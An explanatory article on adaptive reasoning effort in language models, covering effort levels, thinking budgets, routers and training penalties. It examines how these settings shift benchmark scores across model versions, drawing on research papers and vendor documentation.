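# Adaptive Reasoning Effort and Benchmark Scores Across Language Model Versions

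## What is adaptive reasoning effort?

In adaptive reasoning, a language model, or the system around it, decides for each query whether to reason before answering and for how long. The leading commercial models of 2026 work this way. "Reasoning" here means writing out intermediate steps, which the user usually does not see in full, before writing the answer. The extra steps tend to improve answers to hard problems, but they take time and cost money, so vendors have built models that reason little or not at all on a simple factual question and at length on a mathematical proof. A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right, therefore depends partly on how much the model reasoned during the test.

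Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, saw this effect in August 2025 with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. He gave it the same prompt several times, asking for code that draws an otter using a laptop on a plane. About two-thirds of the time, GPT-5 replied at once. The rest of the time, it reasoned for six or seven seconds first and produced a much better picture. Mollick measured the reasoning time, not the amount of text. The quick and slow pictures may also have come from different models, because ChatGPT switched among several models under the single name GPT-5.

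### The basic terms

Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words, and vendors bill by the token. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, while a direct answer has no written reasoning before it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference on a school problem about dividing 10 by two thirds, given to the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. Prompted to go step by step, the model wrote 218 tokens and reached the correct answer, 3/2. The researchers then wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens, or a few words. It added 12 tokens and got the problem wrong.

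They also asked for the final answer without any working, but the model wrote 84 tokens, including working. Asking for a direct answer does not reliably produce one. Across 29 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), an instruction to show no working still got long replies a third of the time, though some of those replies only restated the question.

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates in its chain-of-thought before the visible answer. Vendors usually hide this text but count the tokens and charge for them. Most vendors call the process "thinking". A sample usage record in Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* shows 348 output tokens, with 312 used for thinking and roughly 36 for the visible answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response.

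Customers have had two ways to control how many reasoning tokens a model uses. Reasoning effort is a setting that guides how much the model reasons without fixing an exact amount. OpenAI's values are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", though each model accepts only some of them. A thinking budget caps the number of reasoning tokens. Developers using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, can set it anywhere from 128 to 32,768.

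Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes the budget as a soft limit, and Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that a model may overshoot or undershoot it. *ReasonLab* (2026), an evaluation of prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, found that models set to medium used on average between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, which was 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed. Raising a cap that the models never approach should change nothing, and the setting alone gives a reader little idea of how much reasoning took place.

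The hard stop is a separate control that limits the total number of reasoning and answer tokens. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may return no visible answer, and the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI recommends that developers new to these models leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. A tester who sets the limit too low will mark these blank responses as wrong answers.

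With adaptive reasoning, the customer sets at most a general effort level, and the model decides when to reason and for how long. At medium effort, for example, one of Anthropic's Claude models might answer a factual question directly, then reason at length about a software bug two messages later. The reasoning share is the percentage of a test's questions on which the model reasons before answering.

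Three more terms describe what a tester has tested. A snapshot is a dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The vendor says that a snapshot's weights, the numbers that training produces, will not change. An alias is a name, such as "gpt-4o", that the vendor can point at a new snapshot. A harness is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and default settings, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. A harness can change how much a model reasons without using any official control. For example, Anthropic suggests a harness that adds "Please think hard before responding." to planning steps and "Answer directly without deliberating." to routine confirmations.

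### From prompts to self-set effort

Chain-of-thought began as a prompting technique. Ariel and colleagues trace it to two 2022 papers, one by Jason Wei and colleagues and the other by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues. The prompt from the second paper, "Let's think step by step", is still in use. At that stage, the person writing the prompt chose whether the model reasoned, so readers could see the choice in any test report that printed its prompts.

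OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, built this reasoning into the model itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and published a method for training such models. R1's reasoning could not be turned off. Raschka recalls in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that R1 wrote long replies even to simple prompts, and that DeepSeek kept it separate from its ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3. The Qwen3 models then combined reasoning and ordinary replies in one set of weights, with a switch between them.

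In 2025 vendors offered finer control over reasoning through thinking budgets, but soon began to withdraw them. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude, Claude Opus 4.5 required a budget for extended reasoning. Opus 4.6 still accepted one, but Anthropic had marked the feature for removal and recommended adaptive reasoning instead. Opus 4.7 returns an error if given a budget. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes a similar change at Google, which replaced the numerical budget with a thinking level.

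The stages overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro let developers set a reasoning budget, but if they set none, it adjusted its reasoning to the request. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, adjusted its reasoning at several levels. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explained that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to reason, GPT-5.1 Thinking could decide how hard to reason, and GPT-5.1 Auto could decide which of the two should get the query. Auto is a router, a component that sends each query to one of several models or settings.

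### Models that no longer switch off

Ariel and colleagues report that by November 2026, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accepted requests with reasoning switched off. The details differ by model and appear in the developer documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud.

| Model | What happens when a developer tries to switch reasoning off |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | The API rejects effort "none" |
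| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | The API returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The API returns an error, but a separate setting stops reasoning before the first tool call, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Reasoning goes off, at high effort or below |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No off setting exists |
| Gemini 4 models | The API does not support "minimal", the level nearest to off |

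Anthropic describes thinking on Opus 5.5 as always on, but this means only that the mode cannot be switched off. Anthropic also states that no effort level guarantees reasoning on every request, and that Claude can skip it even at the two highest levels when a request only passes along the result of a tool. An evaluator therefore cannot prevent Opus 5.5 from reasoning about a question or ensure that it does.

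Turning reasoning off, in models that still allow it, does not guarantee direct answers either. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, with reasoning off and asked for the final answer alone. It gave long replies to 76% of the questions on each of two mathematics benchmarks. A judge examined 80 of these long replies and found a step of reasoning in all of them, so the model was still reasoning, but in its visible replies instead of the hidden channel.

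### Model, API and product

How much a model reasons to produce an answer depends on the trained model itself, the programming interface (API) developers use to send it requests, and the product subscribers use.

Training shapes which questions set off reasoning, how long the reasoning runs and how strongly an instruction such as "low" shortens it. Raschka explains that when a user changes the effort level, the weights stay the same and only the number of tokens changes. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the level is a line of text placed before the user's message. Raschka presumes that the company's closed models work similarly, though OpenAI has not published the details. If so, the effect of "medium" depends on how each model learned to respond to it. The *ReasonLab* figures are consistent with this, since average token counts at the same setting vary nearly threefold.

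API vendors choose which effort values a model accepts and what happens when a developer doesn't specify one. There is no standard default. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and its Claude Fable 5.2 to high. Google's Gemini 3 Flash defaults to high and Gemini 3.5 Flash to medium, so a tester who upgrades from one to the other without setting the effort level changes both the model and the effort. Other defaults can also change between versions. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, whereas GPT-5.6 keeps what is available unless the developer asks otherwise. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, independent of effort, in which the model does more work before answering.

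Products add their own settings. Anthropic's help page for the Claude app, *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, lists Haiku 5.5 among the models whose thinking subscribers cannot turn off, although developers can turn it off through the API. An employer's administrator can remove effort levels from the menu or set the default level for new chats. ChatGPT once included GPT-5.1 Auto, which developers could not call through the API.

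Most published benchmark scores come from the API, at settings the tester chose. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports results at max effort unless it notes otherwise. Max is two levels above high and three above medium, the model's default. For the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic used xhigh because that level gave the highest score. Anthropic discloses these choices, and they are not improper, but the scores do not apply to the default setting that a subscriber gets without changing the menu. Subscribers have a reason to keep the default, because higher levels use up their allowance faster.

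The gap could be wide enough to reverse a ranking. In August 2025, Willison (2025) relayed Mollick's observation that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first at high effort but below GPT-4.1, an older model, at minimal effort. ChatGPT users could not be sure which of the two GPT-5 entries resembled the system that answered their questions.

Matching the effort level would not remove every difference. Anthropic notes that a developer's standing instructions change how readily Claude reasons on every request, and that reasoning per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. Many benchmarks ask each question in a new conversation, under the tester's own instructions. A subscriber forty messages into a chat, under the app's instructions, may well get less reasoning from the same model at the same effort level. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the difference is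 hard to estimate.

This makes a score harder to interpret than when the prompt alone determined whether a model reasoned. Suppose a model gets 90% of a test's questions right when it reasons and 60% when it answers directly. If it reasons on only half of the questions, picked without regard to difficulty, it scores 75% with the same weights. A less able model that always reasoned could also score 75%. The score depends on both ability and the amount of reasoning, so a reader who has only the score cannot tell whether a model has become worse or has reasoned less.

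## How does a deployed system decide how much to reason?

Vendors assign this decision to different parts of the system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router that picked a model for each message. Other developers train a single model to reason when the benefit justifies the extra computation. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an effort setting that lets customers steer such a model towards more or less reasoning. Each approach leads to different kinds of mistakes, and vendors have only partly explained how their systems work.

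### The case for reasoning less

Long reasoning on an easy question wastes money. *e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's answers to a puzzle about sharing gold coins among bags. When told to spend 100% effort, the model wrote 1,183 tokens. At 50% effort, it wrote 224 and reached the same correct answer. At the price of $10 per million output tokens listed in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the difference is about one cent per question, or nearly $10,000 for a million such questions.

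Users also have to wait while a model reasons. Kleinman and colleagues point out that a model that returns every exam answer after the time limit is less useful than one that guesses.

Extra reasoning does not help every task equally. OpenAI found that raising GPT-5's effort above low added little when the model had to retrieve facts from a long document, but added "quite a few percentage points" on CharXiv Reasoning, a test of visual reasoning. More reasoning can even do harm. Anthropic warns in *Effort*, a guide for developers, that the max level can make Claude Opus 4.7 overthink some tasks, such as those that require output in a fixed structure. Some benchmarks, including OptimalThinkingBench, now penalize models for reasoning too much as well as too little.

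### A router between models

When GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, ChatGPT's router chose between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI describes them as successors to GPT-4o and o3, respectively, in its system card, a document describing a model and its tests.

The router chose which of the two models would answer each message based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any explicit wish from the user, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over.

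How much that fallback reduced performance depended on the task. In OpenAI's own tests of the API versions at high effort, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and GPT-5 mini scored 91.1%. On a test that simulates customer service for a telecom company, GPT-5 scored 96.7% and GPT-5 mini scored 74.1%. ChatGPT may not have run either model at high effort, so these gaps only roughly indicate the drop in performance for its users.

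OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals from real use: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct where OpenAI could measure that. The system card does not explain how the router weighed these signals.

This kind of feedback probably catches some mistakes better than others. A user who finds a quick answer shallow may switch to the reasoning model, and OpenAI can learn from the switch that the router chose badly, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch. Mistakes on hard questions that look easy are the most likely to go unnoticed, because these questions can mislead both the router and the user.

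Latent.Space's *GPT-5's Router* (2025), a newsletter article from GPT-5's launch day, lists three possible sources of error in such a system: the router can pick the wrong model, the fast model can fail, or the reasoning model can fail. Anyone who sees only the answer will struggle to tell which occurred. The article also argues that any system with reasoning and non-reasoning modes contains some kind of router, whatever the vendor calls it.

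In the API, "gpt-5" was the reasoning model alone, without ChatGPT's router, so a benchmark run on it there did not test the router's choices. Developers could set one of four effort levels, from minimal to high, with medium as the default. Even at minimal effort, it was not the fast model from ChatGPT, which OpenAI sold separately as "gpt-5-chat-latest". OpenAI's announcement does not directly explain why the API had no router, but it stresses developers' control over performance, cost and delay. A developer who can set the effort on every request has less need for a router, and a business may well prefer predictable bills and response times.

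OpenAI said at launch that it planned to combine the models into one. In 2026, Raschka called the automatic mode "probably more miss than hit" and could no longer find it in the menu.

### A price on tokens

A single model can make the same decision if training teaches it what reasoning costs. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A simple score rewards a correct answer and charges for length:

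reward = correctness − price × tokens

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the average reward for two invented questions at two penalties per token.

| Question and response | Chance of being right | Tokens | Reward at a price of 0.0001 | Reward at a price of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, direct answer | 95% | 50 | 0.945 | 0.94 |
| Easy, with reasoning | 99% | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
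| Hard, direct answer | 20% | 50 | 0.195 | 0.19 |
| Hard, with reasoning | 80% | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Reasoning is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the total penalty for the extra tokens. At the lower penalty, the model scores highest by answering the easy question directly and reasoning about the hard one, which is the behavior a vendor would want. At the higher penalty, it scores highest by answering both directly, and its accuracy on the hard question drops from 80% to 20%, even though its ability to solve the problem by reasoning has not changed. The switch happens at a penalty of about 0.00015 per token, so raising the lower penalty by roughly half is enough to cause it.

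The example assumes that the model can tell the easy question from the hard one. Suppose instead that they look alike, and that nine in ten questions are easy. With the lower penalty, answering all of them directly earns 0.87 on average, while reasoning about all of them earns 0.84. Training will therefore favor direct answers, even though they reduce overall accuracy from 97% to 87.5%, with most of the loss on the hard questions. Such a model would look much worse on a benchmark full of trick questions than in everyday use.

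The best price also depends on how much a correct answer is worth to the user. At $10 per million tokens, each token costs a thousandth of a cent. If a correct answer is worth ten cents, that equals the lower price in the table. If it is worth a dollar, each token costs a tenth as much relative to the answer's value, and reasoning is worthwhile even on the easy question. It may be impossible to tell from a question's wording how much the answer is worth, which is a good reason for vendors to let customers set the effort.

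Kleinman and colleagues tested how the size of the per-token penalty affects a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They told the model in each prompt how many points the problem was worth, from one to five, and lowered the penalty for problems worth more. With a base penalty of 0.0001, responses became shorter than before training, but their length did not depend on the points. With a base penalty of 0.001, the model wrote more when more points were at stake, but it averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens on every test set, and its accuracy fell sharply. At that penalty, 1,000 tokens cancel the whole reward for solving a one-point problem.

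A fixed penalty per token is especially harmful on problems that need long solutions. If a correct solution takes 12,000 tokens, even a penalty of 0.0001 per token makes the total reward negative, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up immediately.

### Effort as a fraction of the usual length

Adaptive Effort Control, the method that Kleinman and colleagues propose, avoids a fixed price by comparing each attempt with the model's own successful attempts at the same problem. Training works as follows:

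1. The researchers add a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort." to a problem. The percentage can be anything from 20 to 100.
2. The model attempts the problem 16 times.
3. The program averages the length of the correct attempts and multiplies it by 2.5 to get a reference length.
4. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and shorter than the stated percentage of the reference length. Otherwise it earns nothing.

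If the correct attempts average 2,000 tokens, for example, the reference length is 5,000. The limit is then 5,000 tokens at 100% effort and 1,000 at 20%. For an easier problem whose correct attempts average 200 tokens, the limits are 500 and 100. If no attempt is correct, there is no limit, so the model can keep exploring until it finds a solution. The limit tightens during training as the model finds shorter solutions.

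The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. After training, the models' reasoning was about a third as long, and their accuracy in mathematics was equal or better. Even at full effort, one model spent only about 20% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems.

Half effort therefore means very different amounts of reasoning on different problems. The coin puzzle took 224 tokens at 50%, but a competition problem about coloring the corners of an octagon took 3,503. The model wrote "But I'm not sure." near the end of its reasoning on the octagon problem and still answered incorrectly, giving 73 instead of 371.

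The results were less consistent outside mathematics. The model improved on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, while using fewer tokens. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored lower than before training. A vendor that trains a model to be brief on one kind of problem could lower the model's scores on another.

Kleinman and colleagues tested Adaptive Effort Control, a research method from AWS, only on open models. But at least one commercial developer has used a similar idea. According to Raschka, the Chinese company Moonshot gave its Kimi K2.5 model a token budget for each training problem, based on the length of the model's correct answers. The budget applied only once the model could solve the problem reliably, and training regularly switched back to a phase without budgets. In a test on an earlier Kimi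 model, the method cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

### When training punishes correct reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also fail by teaching a model to stop reasoning altogether. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, study this in a model that begins each response with a marker for either "reason" or "do not reason". They first showed the model about 600,000 examples of each kind so that it could do both, then used reinforcement learning to teach it when to reason.

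The problem arises because a common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for the same question, then encourages attempts above the average and discourages those below it. Suppose three short, correct answers earn 1.0 each, and a long, correct answer earns 0.7 because of its length. The average is 0.925, so training discourages the long answer even though it is correct. After enough such questions, the model may stop reasoning on hard problems as well.

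The method also divides each response's influence by its length, so a token in a 20,000-token response counts a hundredth as much as one in a 200-token response. As a result, the model learns less from long solutions and has more difficulty learning from the opening marker, which is a single token among thousands.

Xu and colleagues based the comparison on correctness alone, then added a small bonus for correct short answers, so a correct long answer never counted against reasoning. They also reduced the discount for length and gave the opening marker ten times its normal weight. Without the extra weight, the model's mix of reasoning and non-reasoning responses hardly changed during training.

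Before reinforcement learning, the model with 7 billion parameters could reason but had not learned when to. It skipped reasoning on 45% of the questions in MATH-500, a relatively easy mathematics test, and on 43% of those in the much harder AIME 2024. The table compares the final model with versions that always or never reason.

| Test | Score, always reasoning | Score, never reasoning | Score, learned choice | Reasoning share, learned choice |
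|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 75.1% | 92.4% | 22.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 65.6% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 20.2% | 64.6% | 90.4% |

The final model used 44% fewer tokens on average than the one that always reasoned. Its higher accuracy may come partly from the additional training as well as from better choices about when to reason. The model that never reasoned still wrote more than 10,000 tokens per AIME 2024 question, so its visible answers must have included a lot of working.

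The researchers also tested a separate router, which chose between a reasoning and a non-reasoning model of the same size. It sent 31% of the AIME 2024 questions to the non-reasoning model and scored 55.3%, about 14 points below the single model that chose for itself whether to reason. This result favors letting the model decide, since it can learn which questions are difficult for it. But the comparison covers only small models and mathematics, so it provides little evidence about how good OpenAI's router was.

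### Effort settings for models that decide

Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At the launch, Anthropic explained that developers previously had to turn extended thinking on or off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), at the default effort level, high, the model reasoned on most queries, and other levels made it more or less selective about when to reason.

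Anthropic's developer documentation partly explains how Claude decides how much to reason. Software writes the effort level into the prompt with the question, and Claude then either reasons first or starts its answer. If it uses tools, it can also reason after each result. At high effort it almost always reasons, and at medium effort it may skip reasoning on simple queries. At low effort it keeps reasoning to a minimum but still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems, at less length than at higher levels.

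Anthropic says that Claude weighs the complexity of each request, but the documentation does not explain how Claude learned to do so. The model may have learned from a penalty for using tokens, from examples, or from both.

OpenAI recommends setting its models' reasoning effort to "none" for tasks where speed matters most, such as voice and classification, and to the highest levels, up to "max", for long research and difficult code. The models also adapt within each level, using fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

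Raschka suspects that OpenAI trained these levels using both length-dependent rewards and examples of the desired amount of reasoning. Developers of open-weight models have disclosed more, and he describes several of their methods. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with an effort value between 0 and 1 in the prompt, and penalized each token more when the value was low. In the invented example above, moving from the lower penalty to the higher one would be like turning the effort down.

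DeepSeek trained separate versions of its V4 model with different length penalties, then combined them into one. Moonshot did something similar for Kimi K3, with nine specialist models covering three effort levels in three areas of work. On simple problems with checkable answers, a correct response earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, but a response that exceeded its token budget earned −1. Because running over scored lower than a wrong answer, this training strongly favors stopping to guess when the model might not finish in time.

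A low setting can also leave a hard problem with too little reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges this for Opus 4.7 and advises developers who see shallow reasoning on complex problems to raise the effort level. It warns that written instructions to reason less can also reduce quality, and that their effect can depend on the exact wording.

### Labels that change meaning

The same effort label can mean different things at different companies. OpenAI describes effort as a guide to how much a model thinks, while Anthropic applies it to all the tokens in a response, including tool calls. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work and how far it goes before consulting the user. A lower effort level could therefore reduce a coding benchmark score because the model checks its work less,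 even if it reasons just as often.

The meaning of an effort label can also change between versions from the same company, even when the default level does not. Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5.5's levels are "calibrated differently" from Sonnet 5's, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking. It describes Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. Opus 4.7 follows its effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium. For that reason alone, Opus 4.7 may score lower than Opus 4.6 when both are tested at low effort.

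Some new model versions drop a reasoning level that earlier ones offered. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers who used "none" to switch to "low" on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which do not accept "none". GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still accept it. A company that follows this advice when upgrading replaces a model that did not reason with one that can, so any improvement in its test results may come partly from the added reasoning.

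The names of effort levels may also differ between an app and the API. Raschka counted six levels in the app for GPT-5.6, from Light to Ultra, and OpenAI's API scale uses neither of those names. Combined with the choice of model, speed and type of work, the six levels gave users 72 possible configurations.

A single effort label may not describe a whole test run, because both companies now let developers change the effort level partway through a conversation on some models. A coding harness can therefore use high effort to plan and low effort for routine steps. Anthropic repeatedly advises developers to test new models at several effort levels on their own tasks instead of carrying over an old setting. Benchmark comparisons should likewise include results at several effort levels.

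## How much does reasoning effort change a benchmark score?

Researchers can measure how reasoning effort affects scores by giving one model the same questions at several effort levels and changing nothing else. The score changes range from small losses to gains that cover most of the scoring scale, depending on the model and the test.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) gives launch-day scores for GPT-5 at all four of its effort levels. Each score combines eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and other skills.

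| Effort level | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 44 |
| Low | 64 |
| Medium | 67 |
| High | 68 |

GPT-5 used 82 million tokens to complete the benchmarks at high effort and 3.5 million at minimal, a 23-fold difference. It scored 24 points higher at high effort than at minimal, gaining 20 of those points between minimal and low and only one in the last step to high. Artificial Analysis placed GPT-5 at low effort between DeepSeek-R1 and o3. The 23-fold ratio applies to GPT-5 in August 2025 and is not a general rule.

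### The largest gains

In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) found a much larger difference on a narrower test. In one example, a patient who used to take 15 mg of a drug now takes 20 mg, and an AI assistant proposes 25 mg. The assistant must also name the "previous dose" to return to if the new one causes problems. The right answer is 20 mg, but the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg. A second AI then grades the assistant's advice, and the model under test decides whether the grade is correct.

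Ekekezie wrote ten cases of this kind in three versions each and ran each version 20 times, for 600 trials per effort level. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model is right when the grader is right and how often it is right when the grader is wrong. A model that ignored the case would score about 0.5.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with no reasoning and 0.942 at xhigh, a gain of about 79 percentage points. The lower score is far worse than guessing. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 accepted every wrong verdict from the grader and often rejected correct ones. In most errors across all the models, the model relied on the field's label in its stated rationale instead of working out which dose came before the change.

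On the same test, Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same at low effort (0.965) as at high effort (0.941). At low effort it also cost about a twentieth as much per trial as GPT-5.2 at xhigh. The 79-point gain therefore depends on a particular weakness in GPT-5.2 as well as on the task. The test also has only ten underlying cases, so the gain is a poor guide to how much effort would help on other tests.

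In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles of 20 types, including sudoku. The model had to give a complete solution in one reply, and a program checked it.

| Effort level | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33% |
| Low | 2.3% |
| Medium | 9.3% |
| High | 20.7% |
| Xhigh | 27.0% |

Waugh correctly describes this as an 81-fold improvement, but GPT-5.2 solved only one puzzle without reasoning. If it had solved two, the ratio would have fallen to about 40. The gain of nearly 27 percentage points is a more stable measure. It is also large compared with the difference between versions. At medium effort, GPT-5 solved 6.0% of the puzzles and GPT-5.2 solved 9.3%, while moving GPT-5.2 from medium to high effort added more than 11 points.

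These puzzles suit reasoning because a solution can require dozens of deductions, each limiting the next. Conflicting instructions pose a similar problem, since a model has to work out which ones take priority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on such conflicts rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort.

Two Claude models in the same experiment did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, then recovered at medium and high effort. With reasoning set to "none", a model can still reason in its visible answer, as Qwen4-Max did. At low effort, the model does this work in its hidden reasoning instead, and may keep it short. The "none" setting therefore doesn't always produce the least reasoning, and a tester who uses it as a baseline may underestimate how much reasoning contributes.

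### Tests that are too easy, or need something else

A model that already answers nearly every question correctly has little to gain from more effort. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) demonstrates this with problems about people standing in a line. Each problem lists facts, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether one person is in front of another. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 200 problems at each of nine sizes, from 4 to 1,024 people, and on another 200 with 2,048 people.

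| Effort level | Accuracy, 4 to 1,024 people | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy, 2,048 people | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 0 | 67.0% | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 1,014 | 64.5% | 3,623 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 1,641 | 85.0% | 10,230 |
| High | 99.9% | 2,052 | 94.0% | 15,130 |

On the shorter lists, low effort scored within 2.3 points of the maximum, so high effort had little room to improve. On the longest lists, low effort did slightly worse than no reasoning, and high effort beat low effort by almost 30 points. A benchmark made only of the shorter lists would therefore show little difference between low and high effort. The longest problems were also worded differently from the others, so length may not explain the whole change.

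More reasoning did not raise the score on every version of the task. Jiang and Zhai reworded the longest problems, for example by replacing "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy". On these, GPT-5.4 scored 65.0% at high effort, using more than 16,000 reasoning tokens per problem, and 67.5% with no reasoning.

Strong models can also plateau well below a perfect score. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measures how well models assign scores, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 at low effort, then improved little at higher effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 at every effort level.

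More effort also helps little when the hard part of a task isn't reasoning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asks models to count objects and trace paths in images. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to xhigh multiplied the cost per question by nearly 100, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two to nine of the 85 questions. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost per question. The models failed to extract the right details from the images, so they had little to reason about.

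Knowledge tests have a similar limit, since a model cannot deduce a fact it never learned. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a comparison of accuracy gains with token use, found that scores on the AIME mathematics competition kept improving substantially up to xhigh. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the extra tokens produced almost no improvement.

### When more effort lowers the score

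Several testers have reported worse results at higher effort. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, ran models at different effort levels on more than 150 web-research tasks, such as finding datasets and checking facts. The table shows the scores from FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance*.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Change in points |
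|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | +1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | −2.0 |

FutureSearch's earlier article, *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, suggests that models use the extra reasoning to second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources. This is plausible because the main difficulty in web research is finding information, but the article gives no examples. FutureSearch also published no error bars. On 150 tasks, GPT-5's decline amounts to little more than two tasks, and Sonnet 4.6's 4.5-point gain to about seven. These differences are too small to support a general claim about which companies' models benefit from higher effort.

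*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a real decline. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B 1,200 questions about the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles. Accuracy was 90.75% at low effort, 94.25% at medium and 92.67% at high, so the model answered 19 fewer questions correctly at high effort than at medium. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount when the researchers replaced the names, dates and numbers in the articles with invented ones and asked 12,000 questions. Both drops were statistically significant.

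High effort still beat low effort, so the curve rises and then partly falls. Medium effort was probably enough for most of these questions, because the article usually contained the necessary information. *The Reasoning Tax* reports similar declines at maximum effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and for GPT-5.2 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

Claude Opus 4.8 shows a weaker form of the same pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to fix problems in real software projects. In the model's system card, Anthropic plots the average of five trials at each effort level. The pass rate peaks at xhigh and is lower at max, though Anthropic describes the two as comparable. Max used more tokens than xhigh without improving the result, whereas Anthropic told users at launch that choosing a level above the default would make the model "spend more tokens to get better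 results".

Chance can also produce an apparent decline. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on four benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it failed eight tasks that it had solved at high and solved five that it had failed. If each of those 13 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time.

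Sun and colleagues ran each Terminal-Bench task only once per level. When they ran another coding benchmark four times, models failed previously solved tasks about as often as chance would predict. Ekekezie checked 15 steps between adjacent effort levels and found no statistically significant decline. When Waugh let Claude Opus 4.6 check its moves as it went, it solved 30.0% of puzzles at its default level and 23.3% at max, a difference of only two puzzles out of 30.

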